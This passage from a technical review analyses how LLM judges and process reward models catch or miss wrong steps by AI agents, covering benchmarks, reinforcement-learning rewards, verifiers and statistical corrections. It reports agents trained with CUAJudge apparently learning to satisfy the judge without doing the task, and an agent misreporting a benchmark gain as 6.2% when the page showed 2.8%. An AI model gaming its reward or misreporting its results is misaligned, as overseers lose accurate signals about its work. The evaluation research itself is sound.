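PRISM shows no clear gain on ProcessBench. The column labels for the two accuracy rates in those results appear to be swapped, judging by the results Xie and colleagues report for the same original PRM. If the labels are swapped back, PRISM found the first error in 58.5% of faulty OlympiadBench solutions, up from 54.6%, but accepted only 72.6% of the correct ones, down from 85.5%. Its combined score fell by about two points on OlympiadBench and hardly changed on easier problems.

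Treating later steps as wrong may also teach a PRM to reject steps that are correct in a different order. A solution that adds the areas of a square and a circle can calculate either area first. If it starts with the square, PRISM could still use the circle calculation as an example of a wrong first step. An agent can often reorder its steps too, for example by opening the refund policy before or after looking up an order. The rise in rejected correct steps is consistent with this problem, but it could also come from the PRM becoming stricter in general.

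PRMBench includes alternative correct solutions to the same problem. The PRM's score on these stayed at 98.7 or above, compared with 99.7 before. This is somewhat reassuring, but a complete alternative solution is a different test from a familiar solution with its steps rearranged. The score for circular steps rose from 55.0 to as much as 66.0, one of the largest gains of any category. This makes sense, since a circular step is also one that appears in the wrong place.

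Agrawal and colleagues report that PRISM improved selection on mathematics and programming problems, with gains of up to 33% in Best-of-N and 22% in guided search. The gains were especially large when a Llama model wrote the solutions. These tests don't confirm the theoretical ceiling, because they add up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and choose the answer with the highest total.

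The results for reinforcement learning are mixed. The researchers trained a small Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above average. Replacing the original PRM with PRISM raised accuracy from 31.2% to 42.5% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems, and from 14.2% to 15.8% on MATH-500. Accuracy fell slightly on two other sets, from 6.3% to 5.9% and from 5.0% to 4.0%. The researchers did not test a reward for right answers alone, so it is unclear whether either PRM was worth using.

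### Do better step judges select better answers?

If false positives limit selection, PRMs that are better at finding errors should pick better answers, but Song and colleagues found practically no relationship between the two in a test of seven PRMs. Each PRM chose among eight solutions from QwQ, a reasoning model, by multiplying the scores of the steps. Somers' D, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was −0.05 between the selection results and the PRMs' scores on PRMBench. Math-Shepherd-7B had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven but the second-best average in selection.

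Song and colleagues see this as a warning that PRMs may reward flawed reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. That is possible, because Best-of-8 checks only the final answer. But the test was unlikely to find a strong relationship, because the seven averages lie between 72.7% and 75.1%, and small random differences could change their order. The errors in PRMBench are also planted, and QwQ may rarely make errors like them.

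In a more controlled comparison, by contrast, the PRMs that found more errors also selected better answers. Xie and colleagues used their three PRMs, which differ only in how their training labels were cleaned, to choose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The selected answer was right 71.5% of the time with the original labels, 74.7% with self-corrections discounted, and 75.9% with both stages of cleaning. The gain has limited practical value, though. Taking the most common of the eight answers gave 75.8%, and a single answer generated without sampling gave 72.7%, more than selection by the worst of the three PRMs.

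For agents, Fan and colleagues compared the two-stage selection from their GAIA test, which uses step labels to choose among the attempts judged successful, with three simpler methods. One picked the first attempt the judge considered successful. The other two used only step labels, one picking the attempt with the most +1 steps and the other picking the attempt with the highest share of them. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 53.

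| Judge | Outcome verdict | Verdict, then steps | Most +1 steps | Highest share of +1 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 30 | 34 | 27 | 29 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 30 | 31 | 26 | 29 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 19 | 27 | 24 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 26 | 20 | 24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 20 | 23 | 22 | 25 |

Adding step labels to the outcome verdict raised the success rate with all five judges. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, it rose from 56.6% to 64.2%, but that is only four more tasks, and with two other judges the gain was a single task. The five results also aren't independent, because every judge chose from the same attempts. A majority vote without any judge solved 26 tasks. The two-stage method solved the same number with DeepSeek-V3.2 and fewer with the Qwen instruct model.

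Step labels alone did worse than outcome verdicts with the DeepSeek and Gemini judges but better with the two Qwen judges. The Qwen thinking model was among the judges that gave too many +1 labels, so a lenient judge's labels can still help rank attempts. This is compatible with the theory because the ceiling assumes a random choice among the attempts that pass, while step labels make that choice partly informed.

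For all five judges, the share of +1 steps was a better guide than the number of +1 steps. A lenient judge gives +1 to most steps, so counting +1 steps favours long attempts, and failed attempts on GAIA tend to be longer than successful ones.

### Reinforcement learning for computer-use agents

Wan and colleagues used SeekJudge to train two agents on tasks from OSWorld, a set of computer tasks with rules that check the final result. The reward combined a score for the whole run with the average score of its steps. On test tasks, the agents trained with SeekJudge succeeded 3.3 percentage points more often than agents trained with OSWorld's rules as the reward (reported standard error 1.15 points). Most of the gain came from one of the two agents.

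The contribution of the step scores is less certain. Adding them raised the success rate from 33.6% to 38.8% in the only setting tested. Giving each step its own reward improved results in two of six settings and worsened them in four, with changes from −10.0 to +10.3 points.

SeekJudge-9B missed most of the wrong steps in offline tests. Wan and colleagues did not measure its false positives on steps during training, but they compared its verdicts on whole runs with those of the rules. The table covers the agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B and includes agents trained with two other judges.

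| Reward during training | Rise in the judge's pass rate | Rise in the pass rate under the rules | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules | – | +16.0 points | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | +13.7 points | +9.5 points | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | +30.1 points | +5.1 points | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | +7.9 points | +5.0 points | 25.6% |

Training can amplify the bias, as it did with CUAJudge, which passed fewer runs than the rule-based checks at the start of training and far more at the end. This suggests that the agent learned to satisfy the judge without completing the task. A false-positive rate measured before training can therefore be much too low for the trained agent. Part of the gap may come from the rules, which sometimes reject valid solutions. On another benchmark, a person rechecked 71 disagreements between a model judge and the rules and agreed with the judge in 48.

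OS-Themis remained stricter than the rules throughout, but the agent trained with it did hardly better on test tasks than the one trained with CUAJudge. Avoiding false positives was evidently not enough, because a judge that rejects many good runs also gives the agent a poor signal.

*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* reports a larger benefit from step rewards. Its judge divides a run into groups of actions that share a subgoal, then multiplies each action's score by its group's score. Training combines these rewards with the outcome reward and credits each step separately. Averaged over three runs, the agent succeeded in 34.5% of tasks on three OSWorld applications, compared with 30.4% when trained on outcomes alone and 31.4% when trained with step rewards from SeekJudge. The percentages imply about 140 tasks, so the gain over outcomes alone is about six tasks.

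The study measured false positives only offline. On CUARewardBench, the judge had a true negative rate of 73.9% and a true positive rate of 87.8%. On CUAStepBench, it caught 57.2% of the wrong steps, compared with 30.8% for SeekJudge using the same underlying model, but 30.6% of the steps it flagged were wrong, compared with 44.0% for SeekJudge. Without a similar check during training, we can't tell whether the agent learned to exploit the judge's remaining errors.

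Both reward schemes may also discourage exploration. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards* gives a completed exploratory action 0.4 and an efficient, useful one 0.8 before applying the group score. Training then compares each step with the average of all steps in the sampled runs, so a sensible search that scores below average counts against the agent. SeekJudge slightly penalizes steps off the correct path, although CUAStepBench labels such a detour correct if the agent recovers from it.

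## Attempts to reduce the bias in judges

Making a lenient judge stricter catches more errors but also rejects more correct work. It is better to improve the judge's ability to tell errors from correct work, which longer reasoning and better evidence have done in some tests. Voting among judges has helped less. Statistical correction can fix an overall score but not the verdict on any single step.

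### More computation

Pandit and colleagues tried two ways of using more computation to judge the olympiad proofs in Hard2Verify. They let the judge reason for longer, and they asked it the same question several times.

Longer reasoning helped all three models tested. For gpt-oss-120B, balanced F1 rose from 61.5 at low reasoning effort to 74.6 at high effort, and for gpt-oss-20B it rose from 59.7 to 70.9. GPT-5 had a relative gain of 12.3%, which implies a rise from about 76 to 86.

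High effort seems to have led to few additional rejections of correct steps. At that setting, gpt-oss-120B's scores imply a TPR of about 94% and a TNR of about 62%. If its TPR was at least as high at low effort, its TNR was only about 45%. Some of the gain could still come from a stricter threshold rather than better discrimination, because balanced F1 doesn't distinguish the two. But when the same model judged agent runs in *Counsel*, high effort produced more real detections and fewer false alarms, so its discrimination improved at least there.

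Repeated judging barely changed balanced F1 in tests by Pandit and colleagues. They sampled 32 sets of verdicts per proof from gpt-oss-20B at low effort, drew between 4 and 16 at random, and took a majority vote on each step. The score stayed well below that of a single high-effort attempt. They suggest that checking a proof is a sequential task, so spending more time on each step helps more than making several rushed attempts.

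Majority voting corrects a judge's occasional mistakes but reinforces its usual verdict, which for a lenient judge is approval. Suppose a judge misses a certain wrong step in 60% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, a majority of 15 will miss it 79% of the time.

Counting a step as wrong after a single objection has the opposite effect. With fifteen attempts, the judge would almost certainly catch that incorrect step, but it would also reject 54% of the correct steps that it has a 5% chance of flagging on each attempt.

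### Letting a minority of judges reject

Jain and colleagues combined verdicts from 14 models on the comments about students' programs. A majority vote had a TNR of only 19.2%, as one would expect when most of the judges are lenient. They also tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. This raised the TNR to 30.9%, with a TPR of 95.5%.

Out of 1,000 comments, about 925 are valid and 75 invalid. The veto rejects about 42 of the valid comments and 23 of the invalid ones, so nearly two thirds of its rejections are mistakes. It also lets 52 invalid comments through.

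The veto still estimates the overall share of valid comments well. It passes 93.5% of comments when 92.5% are valid, because the invalid comments it passes nearly offset the valid ones it rejects. Across the six models whose comments people had labelled, its largest error was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote. If only 70% of comments were valid, a veto with the same TPR and TNR would pass 87.6%, overestimating the share by almost 18 points.

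Missing verdicts also affect the veto less than the majority vote. About 9.7% of the judges' outputs were unusable, often because the judge had not reproduced the comment or line number correctly. Under the majority rule, a comment needs eight "valid" votes, so each missing vote counts against it. The majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points until Jain and colleagues repaired most of the missing data. The veto counts only objections, and the missing verdicts made little difference to its results.

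Finding the right number of votes still requires labeled data, and no number corrects errors that all the judges make. Even a rule that rejected a comment after one objection would miss the 26% of invalid comments that all 14 judges accepted. It would also reject up to 42% of the valid comments, because the judges were unanimous on only 58% of them.

### Correcting the total

A developer who only wants to know how often an agent is right can leave the verdicts alone and correct the total. With *g* as the true share of correct items and *P* as the share that the judge passes, the relation from the first section is *P* = TPR × *g* + (1 − TNR) × (1 − *g*). Solving for *g* gives

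*g* = (*P* − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR − (1 − TNR)).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this estimator to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges, estimates TPR and TNR from a human-labelled calibration set, and adds a confidence interval.

When the judge is weak, the correction is very sensitive to small changes in the pass rate. With a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, the denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, is only 0.21. If the judge passes 92% of the steps instead of 94%, the estimated share of correct steps drops from 90% to 81%. Even with 1,000 steps, the margin of sampling error is about ±1.6 points on *P*, which becomes about ±7.5 points on *g*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the same warning for any judge with a small denominator.

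Here, errors in the measured TPR change the estimated share of correct steps more than errors in the TNR do. Suppose the judge passes 94% of the steps and its measured TPR is 96%. If its real TPR is 98%, the true share of correct steps is 83%, and if its real TPR is 94%, the share is 100%. An error of two points in the TNR changes the estimate by about one point. The TPR has a larger effect because most of the steps are correct, so a small change in how often the judge accepts correct steps affects many of them.

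The correction can't be computed for a judge that passes everything, like the quality gate that Zhang and colleagues studied at a food-ordering company. Such a judge has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that only independent human data can then show how common the faults are. They also point out that the error rates must refer to the same kind of item as *P*. A TNR measured on single steps can't correct the share of whole runs that a judge passes.

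#### Estimating the judges' error rates

Jain and colleagues extended the correction to many judges at once. They had 14 models write comments and the same 14 judge them, which gave 196 pass rates, one for each pair of writer and judge. From these they estimated 42 unknowns: the share of valid comments for each writer, and a TPR and a TNR for each judge. They fitted the estimates to reproduce the observed pass rates while staying close to the values known from human labels, and weighted departures from the known TNRs ten times as heavily as departures from the known TPRs.

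Without human labels, the method's largest error was 15.8 points, because lenient judging and good work both produce high pass rates. With labels for one writer, the method matched the minority veto. With labels for five writers, its error on the remaining writer averaged 1.2 points.

The 1.2-point error makes the regression look better than it is. Calibrating on five writers leaves only one for testing, so 1.2 points is the average of six single errors, while the veto's 2.8 points is the largest of six. The writers were also very similar, with between 92.8% and 95.4% of comments valid for five of the six. The regression is not much better than guessing, without a judge, that each writer matches the average of the other five, which would give an average error of 2.3 points.

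It also assumes that a judge has the same TPR and TNR for every writer, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. The assumption fails on Hard2Verify, where Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but 85.1% of GPT-5's. Suppose 70% of GPT-5's steps were correct and Gemini's TNR was 78.6% for both writers. A developer who measured the TPR on Gemini's own proofs would then estimate that only 62% of GPT-5's steps were correct. A similar correction also gave badly wrong estimates for some of the web agents in AgentRewardBench.

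*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers a method, called PPI++, that uses human labels for the model under evaluation. It starts from the share of correct items in the labelled sample and adjusts it by how much the judge's pass rate differs between the full set and that sample:

estimate = human share in sample + *λ* × (judge's pass rate on full set − judge's pass rate on sample).

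The factor *λ* is chosen to reduce random error. If people find 88% of the sampled steps correct, the judge passes 93% of the sample and 95% of the full set, and *λ* is 0.3, the estimate is 88% + 0.3 × (95% − 93%) = 88.6%. The judge's leniency affects both of its pass rates, so it mostly cancels out in the subtraction. The method needs a new labelled sample for every model.

These corrections don't identify which steps are wrong, so they can't help a developer choose between two attempts or reward an agent for a particular action. If the same error rates apply to two agents, the basic formula can't change their ranking either, because a higher pass rate always gives a higher estimate.

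### Better criteria and better evidence

To improve single verdicts, the judge has to see or check something different. Microsoft Research's Universal Verifier, which *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* introduced in April 2026, does both. It judges agents that browse the web, in these stages:

1. A model writes a list of scoring criteria from the task alone, without seeing the run. In earlier versions a single call wrote and applied the criteria, and it tended to choose ones that the agent had already met.
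2. The verifier rates each screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones.
3. It scores the criteria once from the record of actions and again with the screenshots. If the agent's account conflicts with a screenshot, the screenshot takes precedence.
4. It looks for side effects that the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in the shopping basket.
5. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

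In one run, this procedure caught an agent reporting that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, when the page the agent had opened gave 2.8%. But the checks require many model calls, 65 in a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria.

The verifier gives each run an outcome verdict and a separate process score, which is the share of available points that the agent earned. An agent that reaches a login page and reports that it has no password gets full marks for process but fails on outcome. An agent that gives up after one failed attempt or picks the wrong product loses process points as well. AgentProcessBench's neutral label serves a similar purpose.

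The process score doesn't penalize a step for an earlier error. In one task, the agent had to find the net worth of the member of two boy bands with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer, and then looked up Timberlake's net worth. It lost points for the choice but not for the search. Both steps would count as wrong under error propagation.

#### How much of the gain comes from the model

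The paper reports that the Universal Verifier accepts only 1% to 8% of failed runs, compared with at least 45% for the judge from the WebVoyager benchmark and at least 22% for another judge, WebJudge. But the Universal Verifier used GPT-5.2, while WebVoyager's judge used GPT-4o and WebJudge used o4-mini. The paper also reports results for other combinations of judge and model on its internal set of 140 runs, so we can compare the designs on the same model.

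| Model | Judge | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | WebVoyager's judge | 45% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | Universal Verifier | 36% | 12% |
| o4-mini | WebJudge | 22% | 33% |
| o4-mini | Universal Verifier | 15% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | WebVoyager's judge | 10% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | WebJudge | 7% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% |

Most of the gap in false-positive rate between the Universal Verifier and the other two judges, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, comes from the underlying model. Switching to GPT-5.2 closes 35 of the 44 points for WebVoyager's judge and 15 of the 21 for WebJudge. However, both judges then reject successful runs far more often, which means much of the improvement comes from being stricter.

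The Universal Verifier's design also helps. With each of the three models, it accepts fewer failures and rejects fewer successes than the judge it replaces, which a change of threshold alone couldn't achieve. But it still accepts more than a third of the failures with GPT-4o, and rejects about a third of the successes with GPT-5.2. A developer who used the GPT-5.2 version to select training data would keep few bad runs but discard many good ones.

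The 1% figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers developed the verifier on the same 140 runs, over 32 experiments. On 106 other runs, labelled by outside annotators, it accepted 8% of failures and rejected 31% of successes. WebVoyager's judge with GPT-5.2 accepted 28% of failures and rejected 18% of successes. The Universal Verifier's estimated *d′* is still higher, at 1.9 against 1.5, but the gap is smaller than on the original 140 runs.

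The labels for those 106 runs also favour the Universal Verifier. The annotators first judged each run independently, then saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning and could change their judgements. They changed 34 outcome judgements, 33 of them towards the verifier's verdict. The verifier rejected 62% of the successful runs when measured against the original labels, compared with about a third against the revised ones.

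Some of the changes were clearly justified. In one case, an agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions, and the annotator accepted its choice until the verifier's output showed a cheaper one in the same search results. In other cases, the annotators may have deferred to a confidently worded explanation. The true rejection rate could therefore be anywhere between the two figures.

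A judge this strict can also distort benchmark results. WebVoyager's own judge gives Fara-7B, a small web agent, a success rate of 74.6%, while the Universal Verifier gives it 37.9%. If the verifier makes errors at the same rates as on the two labelled sets, the true rate is about 49% to 55% by the correction formula. WebVoyager's judge therefore greatly overstated the agent's success rate, but the Universal Verifier may understate it by more than ten percentage points.

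#### Agreement about process

The Universal Verifier agrees with people less about process than about outcome. Cohen's kappa for outcome is 0.64 on the internal set and 0.58 on the external set, while for process it is 0.59 on the internal set and 0.43 on the external set. On the external set, the verifier approved the process in 20% of the runs where people did not, compared with 8% for outcome.

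People also disagree about process. The outside annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57 for outcome and 0.36 to 0.45 for process. So the verifier agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another, but for process that is a low standard. The score also covers a whole run, so these results don't show whether the verifier could label single steps reliably.

Improving such a judge often means making it less harsh. Early criteria included requirements the user had never stated. For a task about finding a concert and songs by its performers, the criteria included ticket details and web links, and a good run failed with five points out of nine. In a later experiment, an AI research agent revised the verifier's prompts. In one of its most useful changes, the agent added an instruction to ignore trivial faults, such as approximate walking times, which corrected the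 verdicts on more than ten wrongly rejected runs. The agent's effect on overall agreement is harder to measure, because kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 even when the prompts stayed the same.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, instead had a model rewrite its judging criteria after seeing labelled examples of its mistakes. On τ-bench, their method, RubricForge, accepted 6 of 52 failed runs, compared with 9 for a general set of criteria. This difference of three runs could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.248). With either set of criteria, the judge rejected eight of the ten successful runs.

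### Judges that can inspect the environment

The Universal Verifier still depends on what the agent's screenshots happened to show. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge gather its own evidence. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 labelled runs involving web searches, files, databases and office software. On search tasks, the judge can look up the facts on the web. On the other tasks, the benchmark replays the agent's actions to recreate the final state, so the judge can open the finished document or query the database before giving its verdict.

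With these tools, GPT-5-mini's F1 rose from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64.5 to 77.3. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools, scored 75.1. The gains varied by task, with GPT-5-mini improving by 31 points on presentations but by less than two on databases.

More reasoning did not have the same effect. With tools, GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did about equally well with thinking on and off. But allowing DeepSeek-V3.2 more rounds of interaction with the environment raised its score on every kind of task tested. This is consistent with judges of tool use mainly lacking information rather than reasoning ability.

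It is less clear that the tools reduced positive-label bias. Shi and colleagues report only ordinary F1, which ignores correctly rejected failures. On the office tasks, the judges may have been too harsh without tools. Each of these tasks has two runs, and if one run in each pair succeeded, a judge that approved everything would have an F1 of 66.7. Without tools, GPT-5-mini scored 45.1 on presentations. On such a balanced set, that score is possible only if it rejected at least 42% of the successful runs. Much of its improvement with tools could therefore come from accepting successful runs that it had previously rejected.

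The final state also doesn't show everything that happened in earlier steps. If an agent deletes a file and later restores it, the folder may look untouched. Judging single steps would require the replay to stop after each one so that the judge could inspect the state. Even then, the judge would have to decide whether an unsuccessful search had been worth trying.

### Training on labelled agent runs

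Fan and colleagues trained a judge directly on AgentProcessBench, using reinforcement learning on 800 of the 1,000 runs with StepAcc as the reward. On the other 200 runs, the judge's StepAcc rose from 55.3% to 74.6%.

Part of this gain may not reflect better judging. If the test runs resemble the whole benchmark, labelling every step as correct would score about 63%, so a model could gain the first eight points just by learning which label is most common. Five agents also attempted every task, so unless the split kept each task's runs together, the judge could have been trained on other attempts at the test tasks, which would make the test easier.

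The result also says little about neutral steps, which are too rare to affect StepAcc much. Consider two judges on a set where 63% of steps are correct, 5% neutral and 32% wrong:

| | Correct steps labelled properly | Neutral steps labelled properly | Wrong steps labelled properly | StepAcc | Average of the three rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90% | 0% | 55% | 74.3% | 48.3% |
| Judge B | 85% | 60% | 57% | 74.8% | 67.3% |

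Judge A mislabels every neutral step and Judge B labels most of them correctly, yet their StepAcc is almost the same. Fan and colleagues give no separate figures for the three labels after training, so the result they report could fit either judge.

Using StepAcc as the reward could even make the problem worse. Suppose a judge evaluates a search that found nothing and estimates a 50% chance that people labelled it correct, a 40% chance that they labelled it neutral and a 10% chance that they labelled it wrong. The judge earns the highest expected reward by answering "correct". Because neutral steps are rare, "neutral" will seldom be the most likely label for a doubtful step, so training will discourage the judge from using it.

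A reward based on the average of the three rates would remove this incentive, because each neutral step would count about 13 times as much as a correct one. But the judge would probably also call more correct steps neutral. It would have few reliable examples to learn from, because the whole benchmark has only about 450 neutral steps.
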